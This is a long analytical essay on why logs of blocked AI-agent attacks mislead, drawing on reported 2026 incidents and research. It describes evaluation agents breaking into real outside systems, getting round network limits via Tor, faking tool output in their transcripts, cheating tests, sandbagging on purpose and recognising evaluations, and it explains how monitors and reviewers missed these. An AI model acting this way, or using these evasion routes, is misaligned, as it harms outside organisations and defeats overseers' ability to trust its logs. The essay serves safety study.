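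A replayed agent can't react to a safeguard, which matters least when the safeguard ends the run the first time it steps in, as Anthropic's classifier for test environments does. The blocked agent gets no second try, so a replay up to that point leaves out little of what it could have done. The replay still leaves out what other agents could have done. In July, one agent's notes were available to the next, which could have started from where the first was stopped.

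## Which attempts reach the log

The company with the billing software might search a year of transcripts for "permission denied" and find 400 attempts to read closed files, none of them successful. The search guarantees that result because it matches only attempts that were refused. When an agent finds an open copy of the settings file, the operating system returns the contents without an error message and the agent carries on with its job, so the successful attempts in the same archive look like ordinary work.

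The attempts that people examine may not be representative of the attempts that agents made, because some attempts are more likely than others to be made, recorded or examined. This distortion is called a selection effect. Agents attack some barriers and leave others alone, logging tools and alarms pick up only some of those attacks, and people read only some of the resulting records.

The distortion is worst when successes are missing from the log more often than failures. In a hypothetical case, agents try to get past a safeguard 1,000 times and succeed 50 times. A monitor records 90% of the failures, since denials are easy to detect, but only 20% of the successes. The log then contains 855 failures and 10 successes. A reader would conclude that about 1.2% of attempts succeed, when the true figure is 5%. Collecting ten times as many attempts would not reduce this error.

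### Wald's aircraft

The best-known example of a selection effect concerns bombers in the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald studied how to protect them in a series of memoranda he wrote in 1943 for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular story, American officers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, and Wald told them to armour the places with no holes, because the aircraft hit there had not come back. The memoranda contain no confrontation with officers and no picture of a bomber covered in red dots, but W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group, did recall in 1980 that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

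In one example from the memoranda, 400 aircraft fly a mission and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, and eight have between three and five. The damaged aircraft survived a total of 102 hits, so someone who looked only at the returning aircraft might think that hits were harmless.

Wald assumes that enemy fire caused all 20 losses and that every hit is equally dangerous. If *q* is the chance of surviving one hit, the 32 aircraft that came back with one hit are the survivors of about 32/*q* aircraft, the 20 with two hits are the survivors of about 20/*q*², and so on. Altogether, these groups have to account for the 80 aircraft that did not come back unharmed:

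32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing an aircraft down.

Wald's calculation works because he knew how many aircraft had taken off. An operator knows how many agent runs it started, but usually not how many included an attack, so it can't work out how many successful attacks are missing from the log. Wald also needed to know how often enemy fire would hit each part of an aircraft to work out which part was weakest. The equivalent rate is harder to estimate for a computer system, because attackers choose their targets, mostly easy ones, while enemy gunners could not aim well enough to choose between an engine and a wing.

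### Attacks that nobody tries

Herley and Dinei Florêncio, a colleague at Microsoft, asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though many are careless about security. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), they argue that an attacker who targets a large population needs a method that is profitable on average. Someone who uses their dog's name as a bank password is easy to rob if the thief knows the name, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

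Suppose each name costs a dollar to find, and one name in 10,000 opens an account with $1,000 in it. The thief then spends $10,000 for every $1,000 stolen. Nobody does this for long, so the account's owner goes years without a break-in, which is hardly evidence that the password works.

The argument depends on what an attack costs. An agent that could find each name for a tenth of a cent would spend $10 for every $1,000, and the same password would then be a bad one. If attacks are getting cheaper, a log with few attacks is therefore weaker evidence about the future, even when the system and its safeguards stay the same.

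An agent can also try many targets briefly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that could not reach the fictional target of a hacking exercise. It instead scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the real internet and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. Some of the other targets may have logged the scan, and their owners could truthfully count it as a blocked attack, even though the agent barely tried them before moving on.

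Automated scans like this inflate any count of blocked attacks. The total also depends on what counts as one attack, since a firewall might record a scan of 1,000 ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) as one attack or as 1,000. A company that reports blocking a million attacks a day may not have faced a serious attacker all year.

Honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, have a related limitation. Anyone who connects to one is suspect, but most visitors are automated scans and opportunists who try every address they find. An attacker with a particular victim in mind has little reason to visit a decoy elsewhere, and a careful one may recognise it and leave. Honeypot logs are therefore useful for learning which attacks are common, but much less useful for judging whether a safeguard would stop a determined intruder.

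Siren, which the press also called a honeypot, differs from an ordinary one because Anthropic knew how many runs it had started and could therefore count those in which nothing happened. An ordinary honeypot has no record of the attackers who stayed away.

### Firms that report more incidents

If attackers prefer some targets to others, comparing firms by their number of incidents can give perverse results. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme's review of the research, *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), shows how a simple correlation can make it seem that spending more on security, or installing updates, leads to more break-ins.

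The main reason is that the firms differ in threat and exposure. A bank has more worth stealing than a bakery, so it attracts more attackers and spends more on security. It also has more computers, which give attackers more places to start. When researchers account for these differences, better security does help to explain which firms avoid break-ins, especially if they measure security in several ways.

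Differences in detection can widen the gap between organizations' incident counts. Suppose a bakery faces 10 serious attacks, five succeed, and it notices one of those five. A bank faces 100, 10 succeed, and it notices nine. The bank reports nine times as many incidents as the bakery, even though it stopped 90% of its attacks and the bakery stopped half.

The same caution applies to AI developers and testers. A developer or tester that has published several incidents may have run more dangerous tests than its competitors or searched its archives harder. Outsiders also see only the incidents that become public. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story from September 2026, mentions that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters made it public.

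### Incidents that sat in the archive

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April.

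All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, which builds such tests for AI developers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live customer or business data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The sixth run was the one in which the model scanned 9,000 targets.

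Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. The attacks had succeeded, but for up to three months nobody on either side knew. The transcripts recorded the attacks in detail, but nobody had read the relevant ones until Anthropic started looking, and it then found the attacks within about a day.

OpenAI had a very similar case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular found OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access during a test and had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company.

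The July review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. To save time, the review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The discovery brought the total to seven runs, and the oldest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

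Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other work. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is considerably better evidence than the July review. Finding all four known incidents shows that the search can detect attacks of that kind, but it was a fairly easy test because Anthropic designed the search after learning what the incidents looked like. The 98% of transcripts that showed no sign of internet access never reached the closer review, so the search could have missed an attack on another machine inside a private network.

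The result also depends on where Anthropic drew the severity line. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites and systems, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic rated all of these as much less serious than the earlier incidents, with minimal effect on the outside world, so they don't contradict the September result. Someone counting safeguard failures might still want to include several of them, particularly those in which Claude got around a restriction.

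The form may be the one described in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic notified the police about the tip on 7 October, four weeks after its September report. A website that invites tips from the public probably wouldn't flag another tip as an intrusion, so a log of blocked attacks would be unlikely to include it.

Even when a monitor correctly flags a problem, human reviewers may dismiss the warning. In a separate review of training environments, reviewers at Anthropic had dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

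### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident through an alert that had little to do with the attack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed on 28 July 2026 that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

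AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models. The actions began on 25 July, so they had gone on for up to three days before anyone noticed.

The agent had used Tor to get around some of the network restrictions imposed by GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. The unusual traffic set off the alarm, but the fake identities the agent created to win approval for its code did not. If GitHub had been less restrictive, the agent might never have needed Tor, and AISI might have learned of the attack much later or not at all. AISI says it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

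The most serious attempts failed mainly because people outside the institute were careful. A maintainer of the project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's sandbox did not stop these attempts, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, but they had little reason to, since they could already reach what they wanted online.

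Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, far higher than either of Anthropic's rates. Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is one in about 69 million. Anthropic's two rates differ mostly because the larger archive contains a great deal of work that had nothing to do with hacking. Neither rate measures how often a model attacks outsiders when it has the chance.

AISI's 8% also has problems. The evaluation behind it set off an alarm, so it isn't a random sample of AISI's evaluations. Misconfigured instructions also led agents in some runs to believe they could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Until it finishes, the lack of an alarm can't count as evidence that nothing happened in an evaluation.

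### When no alarm sounds

An alarm depends on what somebody noticed, so it doesn't show whether an attack succeeded. In June an alarm sounded at OpenAI, but the attack continued. In Anthropic's incidents, the attacks succeeded and no alarm sounded. The absence of an alarm could also mean that no agent attacked, as with AISI's sandbox, or that an attack failed without anyone noticing.

A safeguard's owner can therefore count an attack as failed only if there is separate evidence that it failed. For one attempt on one file, a denial that matches an access rule would be enough. The absence of an alert from a monitor is evidence of failure only to the extent that the monitor would have caught a successful attack.

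Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents. Its new monitors, which can block an agent's actions as it works, caught this behaviour reliably. Auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor therefore classified the attack as harmless. Anthropic called it concerning that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor. Three incidents are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the miss shows that this monitor can fail to flag a successful attack.

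### A clean sample of 1,000

Reading a random sample of transcripts avoids some of these problems, because the reader doesn't need to know in advance what an attack looks like and every transcript is equally likely to be chosen. But a sample can easily miss rare attacks.

Anthropic's July figures make a convenient example. If six of 141,006 runs contain a successful attack, each transcript drawn at random has about a 1 in 23,500 chance of being one of them. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none is

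(1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.958

So about 96% of such samples would contain none of the six runs, even though the archive includes attacks on three real organisations. A reader would need about 15,400 transcripts for an even chance of drawing at least one of the six, and about 55,000, or nearly two-fifths of the archive, for a 95% chance.

The clean sample still puts an upper bound on the attack rate. By the rule of three, 1,000 transcripts without an attack give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, or about 420 runs in an archive of this size. An operator with this sample could have defended the true statement that fewer than about 420 runs contain a successful attack, but would have been wrong to say that no agent got out.

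A targeted search can do far better than a random sample, as Anthropic's did when it found three incidents in a day. But a clean result covers only the transcripts the search could pick out, which is why it missed the January incident. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would almost certainly have missed that incident too, but it would have provided a sound estimate of how much it could miss.

These calculations assume that a reader recognises every successful attack they see. In several of the runs, the model described real systems as part of the exercise, and a hurried reader might have believed it. If a reader recognised only half of the successful attacks, the chance of reporting no successful attacks in a sample of 1,000 would rise from 96% to about 98%.

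## Whether the log is complete and genuine

Readers can recognise a successful attack only if the transcript includes it and records it accurately. In the billing example, the thirty lines might show only half of what the agent did, or the agent might have altered the machine's recorded reply. Some of OpenAI's agents altered output in their own transcripts in July 2026. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI's offices, reported candidly how far they could trust the records.

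### The first 285 transcripts

The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They worked from a copy of the agents' main message board and a growing set of transcripts. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names starting with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to share them. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. They also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like messages.

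The transcripts were harder to collect. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, but most of the attack was missing from this set. The investigators took a random sample of messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them.

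For the last visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler text search for any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought their total to about 1,300. The investigators learned only during this visit that agents had successfully altered some of the recorded output.

The larger set is useful for studying what the board's users did, but less useful for counting failed attacks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. If an agent tried the outbound controls on its own, got a refusal and gave up, its transcript probably isn't in the set. The investigators also saw only one transcript from before the package service was rebuilt on 6 July, so they can't tell from their data how often earlier attacks failed.

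### Tracing 100 messages

To find out how much the larger set covered, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93. For six more, it found only the agent that had probably written the message, and for the last one, it found neither.

They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured "a bit over 90%" of it. The sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. One message in 100 was untraced, so the 95% upper bound on the share written by agents outside the set is nearly 5%. Seven actions were missing, so the upper bound on the share of activity lost is about 13%. The transcripts still cover most of what agents posted, but the check started from messages, so it could not detect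 an agent that attacked something and never posted about it.

The gaps matter more for failed attacks than their size suggests. Three of the missing actions came after the agent's transcript had ended, in one case by two hours, so a reader would have thought the agent had stopped when it was apparently still working. Two others were messages posted during a stretch that a container reset had wiped. The reset returned the transcript and the agent's memory to an earlier point but left messages on the board intact. The same agent had posted both messages, and it later expressed confusion about posts that were no longer in its memory.

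The investigators used a separate method to estimate that resets had wiped 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. The calculation initially gave 7.5%. OpenAI redacted the number of resets and the investigators' reasons for lowering the figure, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

The missing few per cent may contain a disproportionate share of attacks, including failed ones, because an attack can destroy its own record. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent altered some output, probably because the agent had crashed something it needed to keep running. Wijk and colleagues also saw weak signs that some resets followed agents' attempts to break out of their containers.

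The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent looked up the time, and tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Such an error could matter when deciding whether an agent stopped because of a block or had stopped before it.

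### Altered output in 96 transcripts

The agents tampered with their transcripts because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. They concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read each transcript to check that the agent had captured its flag in the intended way, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's grader never read the transcripts. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, so they looked for a way to make their transcripts show that they had done so.

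In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had altered the recorded output of a tool call. In one, the agent runs a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small tests of this kind. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but could not rule them out.

Finding none is fairly weak evidence, because the automated search also missed several simple alterations, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues argue more convincingly that tampering without leaving a trace is much harder than these tests, and that if agents had managed it, the investigators would expect to have seen some intermediate cases. The agents also had to prepare their alterations through steps that appear in the transcript. They seem not to have altered their recorded reasoning, in which some of them announced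 excitedly that a test had worked.

Readers can't count on agents to be open about what they did. AISI found that models often cheated in its hacking evaluations without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

The agents at OpenAI wanted to fake successes, so a success in these transcripts is more suspect than a failure. The investigators describe no case of an agent disguising a break-in as a failed attempt. But many agents wanted to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, which could have removed all record of an attempt. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in doing this by 13 July, but agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that.

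The message board has a similar weakness as evidence. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines running the package service. Wijk and colleagues think agents are unlikely to have changed the board much, because the agents had little reason to and their earlier attempts to delete messages had failed. But the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

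### What OpenAI says about its own logs

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, is more reassuring. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two accounts cover different things. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 evaluation transcripts that OpenAI gave them, nearly all from one week, and their finding concerns the output in those transcripts. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs, but its statement covers only the attempts it noticed and only the logs that its graders and monitors see.

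Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's monitors may read a separate log that the agents' alterations did not affect. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it, which would be consistent with what the investigators found. The log would then accurately record what the tool returned, even where the tool had returned something false. But if the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, and OpenAI means that the output in them is true, the accounts contradict each other. Neither report describes the monitors' log well enough to determine which is the case. The claim about graders is easier to accept, because altering a transcript can't mislead a grader that doesn't read it.

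OpenAI's statement therefore does not justify disregarding the 96 altered transcripts. Anyone judging a failed attack from the files the investigators received would have to allow for false output, whatever OpenAI's monitors saw.

Another organisation's records can help to check a log. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials its agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside storage account that the agents had used. These findings strongly support the main account of the break-in, but they are not evidence about an attempt that failed inside a sandbox at OpenAI, which would normally leave no trace at another company.

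### GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

Some of the errors they caught were plain mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed the altered output.

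The investigators also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent opened a pull request in Hugging Face's private code and described it as temporary diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary had, if anything, made too much of it, because other agents on the message board had approved the request. Wijk and colleagues suspect that their material may make the agents look better intentioned than they were, and perhaps also more impressive and better coordinated.

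They noticed no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed one. In July, the model had cooperated with other agents on things it knew were out of bounds. It cheated in 12.6% of runs in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

For failed attacks, the tendency to adopt the agent's point of view is probably the most harmful of these problems. An agent that gives up often explains why, and a sympathetic reader may copy that explanation into the summary, for example by crediting the firewall because the agent blamed it.

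The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built did far better in testing, but it only had to sort transcripts into a few classes. Wijk and colleagues were asking open-ended questions about hundreds of agents working together. They thought a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but without those readers they could not have done the investigation in the time they had.

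The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, used language models to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that these reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript even whether the agent had succeeded at its task. CAISI started giving them the recorded score. It also gave them the intended solution, which greatly reduced false alarms about unintended solutions.

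CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a further precaution. Several models review each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports only cases with an average rating of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of a single reviewer's random errors, but not of errors that all the reviewers share.

### Runs with the wrong label

The recorded score helps reviewers only if it is right, and agents' own reports are a poor substitute for it. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a flaw in a real program, write an input that triggers it and repair the program. They studied 200 randomly chosen transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5. In some failed runs, the agent claimed a successful repair without checking it, or emphasised the steps that had worked and played down the failed tests. Shi and colleagues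 don't report how often this happened.

The score depends on what the testers count as success. On the first 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 found and repaired some flaw in 19.2% of runs, but its repair stopped the crash the testers had in mind in only 7.6%. Shi and colleagues count both as valid successes. If they had counted only repairs that stopped that crash, they would have recorded about 60% of these successes as failures, and about two-thirds for the newer GPT-5.4 on a larger set of tasks. In a test of a safeguard, this stricter rule would be a serious mistake, because it would record an attack as failed even when the attacker got in through an unexpected hole.

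A small share of the repairs had a different problem. The agent had added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying defect in place. If someone later retried the original input, the attack would fail, and the log would seem to show that the flaw was gone.

A run can also be wrongly labeled a success. Hamin and Edelman, who work on CAISI's evaluations, describe agents that passed a test without doing what it was meant to measure. Some found the answers to hacking exercises online. Others passed a programming test by disabling a check in the code. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a known software flaw, some agents overloaded the target server instead. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on that benchmark, compared with at least 0.3% on Cybench. A person confirmed every case, but the AI reviewers may have missed others.

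Cheating like this can make a later failed attack look like better evidence than it is. Suppose an agent appears to break into an unprotected server in 20% of baseline runs, but in a quarter of those it only crashed the server, so its real break-in rate is 15%. If it then fails ten independent times against a safeguard, the likelihood ratio for a perfect safeguard over a useless one is about 5, while the recorded scores would give about 9. An operator who mainly wanted the server to stay up would rightly count the crashes as successful attacks.

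Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, and CAISI could explain why several kinds never worked. All 14 models in its Cybench data tried to guess a flag at least once, and none ever guessed right. On both hacking benchmarks, some models edited their own copy of the target's code, apparently to weaken the real target, but changing the copy could not affect it. A safeguard caused the failure only on the programming test, where some models edited the tests that would grade their work and the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

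## Agents that hold back

The agents that CAISI caught were cheating to look more capable than they were. An agent could also fail a test on purpose to look less capable. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Suppose the company with the billing software tests its access rule by telling an agent to get the settings file by any means. The agent notices an unprotected copy in a nearby folder and leaves it alone. It runs one command that it expects the operating system to refuse, gets "permission denied" and reports that it found no way in. A careful reader who checked the denial against the company's rules would conclude that the safeguard had blocked the attack. The rule did block that command, but the agent could have got the settings from the copy it ignored.

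A sandbagging agent fails because of what people would conclude if it succeeded. Other kinds of underperformance look similar but have different causes. An agent that refuses usually does so openly, as AISI's model B4 did when it apologized thousands of times. An agent may also make little effort because of a habit it picked up in training, which plausibly explains why GPT-5.2 tended to stop early when it was failing to escape from a container. Testers can also cause underperformance through poor elicitation, by giving the agent a small budget, bad tools or unhelpful instructions.

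Testers can exclude open refusals from their results. When AISI asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, the model refused in 64% of runs, and AISI excluded those runs from its success rate, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If an agent had held back without saying so, its runs would have been counted as failed attacks.

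### An attacker with a reason to lose

A hired red team normally gains something by breaking in, but in an AI control evaluation, testers may ask a model to attack safeguards that will later restrain that same model. If the model wanted more freedom later, it might do best to fail on purpose, because operators who trust their safeguards are likely to give it more access.

Even a small chance of this limits what failed attacks can show. Take the better agent from the earlier example, which fails 20% of the time without a safeguard. Ten independent failures gave a likelihood ratio of about 9.8 million for a perfect safeguard over a useless one. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is failing every attempt on purpose, whether or not the safeguard works. If the safeguard is useless, the probability of ten failures in a row is then

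0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^10 ≈ 0.05

The ratio falls from 9.8 million to about 20, and no number of further attempts can raise it above 20.

Baseline runs help if the agent holds back every time, because it will also do badly without the safeguard and the testers will see that it is a poor attacker. But an agent might succeed without the safeguard and fail on purpose with it. The testers would then see a large difference between the two sets of runs, as they would with a good safeguard.

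Models have been able to underperform selectively since at least 2024. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites two demonstrations from that year. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could lower their performance to roughly that of a weaker system. Greenblatt and colleagues studied "password-locked" models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password.

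In both cases people had arranged for the model to underperform. The law firm CMS summarized AISI research from December 2025 in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). According to the summary, models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but there was not yet evidence that they tried it spontaneously. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists a form of sandbagging among the ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm.

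### Cedar, Oak and three honest models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, set up a contest between two teams of three or four people to find out whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. The red team trained five models, some of which held back. The blue team had to work out which models held back, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them. It also had a small model that it knew to be honest, for comparison.

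Two of the five models held back. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tests unless the prompt contained its password. In one question, it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar wrote out a similar list, made what looked like a careless mistake and answered 8. The smaller model also got it wrong, answering 6.

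Oak is the closer parallel to a failed attack. It held back only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, and only when its instructions described the available tools in the usual layout. Changing the indentation by two spaces restored its performance. This is worrying for baseline runs, because adding a safeguard often changes an agent's instructions or surroundings more than that.

The red team also gave some models odd habits to attract false accusations. Baobab, an honest model, overused double negatives, as did Oak. Maple, also honest, sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was simply a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was and seemed to perform suspiciously badly for its size.

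In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% sure that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it recommended deploying only Cedar.

The blue team's only correct answer was Oak, and it was partly luck. The team suspected Oak of holding back on the hacking exercises because changing the prompt had raised its score by 8 percentage points. But the team was even more suspicious of Oak on a reasoning test, where Oak was not holding back.

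In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples from a stronger model. It caught Cedar this way and reduced its suspicion of Maple to 49%, just under the limit for clearing a model. It also wrongly reduced its suspicion of Oak to 49%. It had run out of time before training Oak on a hacking exercise, which later analysis suggests would have exposed Oak. The final score was two out of five.

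| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar, and the odd habits made honest models look guilty |
| Prompting for better performance | Unreliable |
| Deception probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives |
| Training on a correct example of the same task | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but sometimes improved honest models too |
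| Training on other tasks, or training against refusals | Ineffective |

An operator who has only a log of failed attacks can only read transcripts, which worked badly here. Deception probes have a particular weakness with agents. The red team included hacking exercises partly because a model can fail them without stating anything false, and the team expected this to leave a probe less to detect.

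Training was by far the most effective method, and a single correct example was enough to restore all the ability the models had been withholding. Training is harder to apply when a safeguard has never failed, because the correct example would have to be a successful attack, which nobody has. Examples from tasks on which the models were not holding back didn't help. A successful attack on a deliberately weakened version of the safeguard might be similar enough to work, but the contest did not test anything like that.

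When training raises an agent's success rate, testers may not be able to tell whether the training uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. The distinction is less important for judging a safeguard, because the agent is a stronger attacker either way. If this stronger attacker also fails against the safeguard, that is better evidence that the safeguard works than the original failure was.

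The contest probably makes today's models look harder to catch than they would be. The red team built the sandbagging into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where the blue team might have read it. In an easier trial round, when the red team made little effort to disguise the sandbagging, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and trying prompts. But Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden ability may be easier to restore in a password-locked model than in one that holds back for its own reasons. Both sandbagging models in the final came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the contest can't provide a detection rate.

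### Models that suspect a test

An agent has to recognise tests in order to hold back only during them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model judges that it is being tested, even if that judgement is wrong.

*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an April 2026 experiment in which AISI tested how much OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could find out from inside a sandbox that initially had almost no network access. The agent worked out that AISI was running it, inferred the full name of the employee in charge and reconstructed a history of some of the institute's research. AISI tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent kept finding others. Removing every clue may not work either, because an unnaturally empty machine is itself a clue. AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent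 can discover if it looks, but an agent busy with a task might never check.

Current models often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated, even when they aren't instructed to. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

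A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and it can believe so without acting on that belief. Anthropic tried to measure how often test awareness affects what a model does. It used tools that read the model's internal activity and scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

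These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The complaint is reasonable, because a model that suspects it is being tested might hide an ability, behave better than usual or work harder, and the 43% could include cases of all three.

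### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

AISI's replays of its July incident are a useful comparison because AISI changed what a model knew and recorded what it did. In that incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project while describing the people it was targeting as simulated. It seems plausible that the model would have stopped if it had understood that they were real.

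Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full record with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

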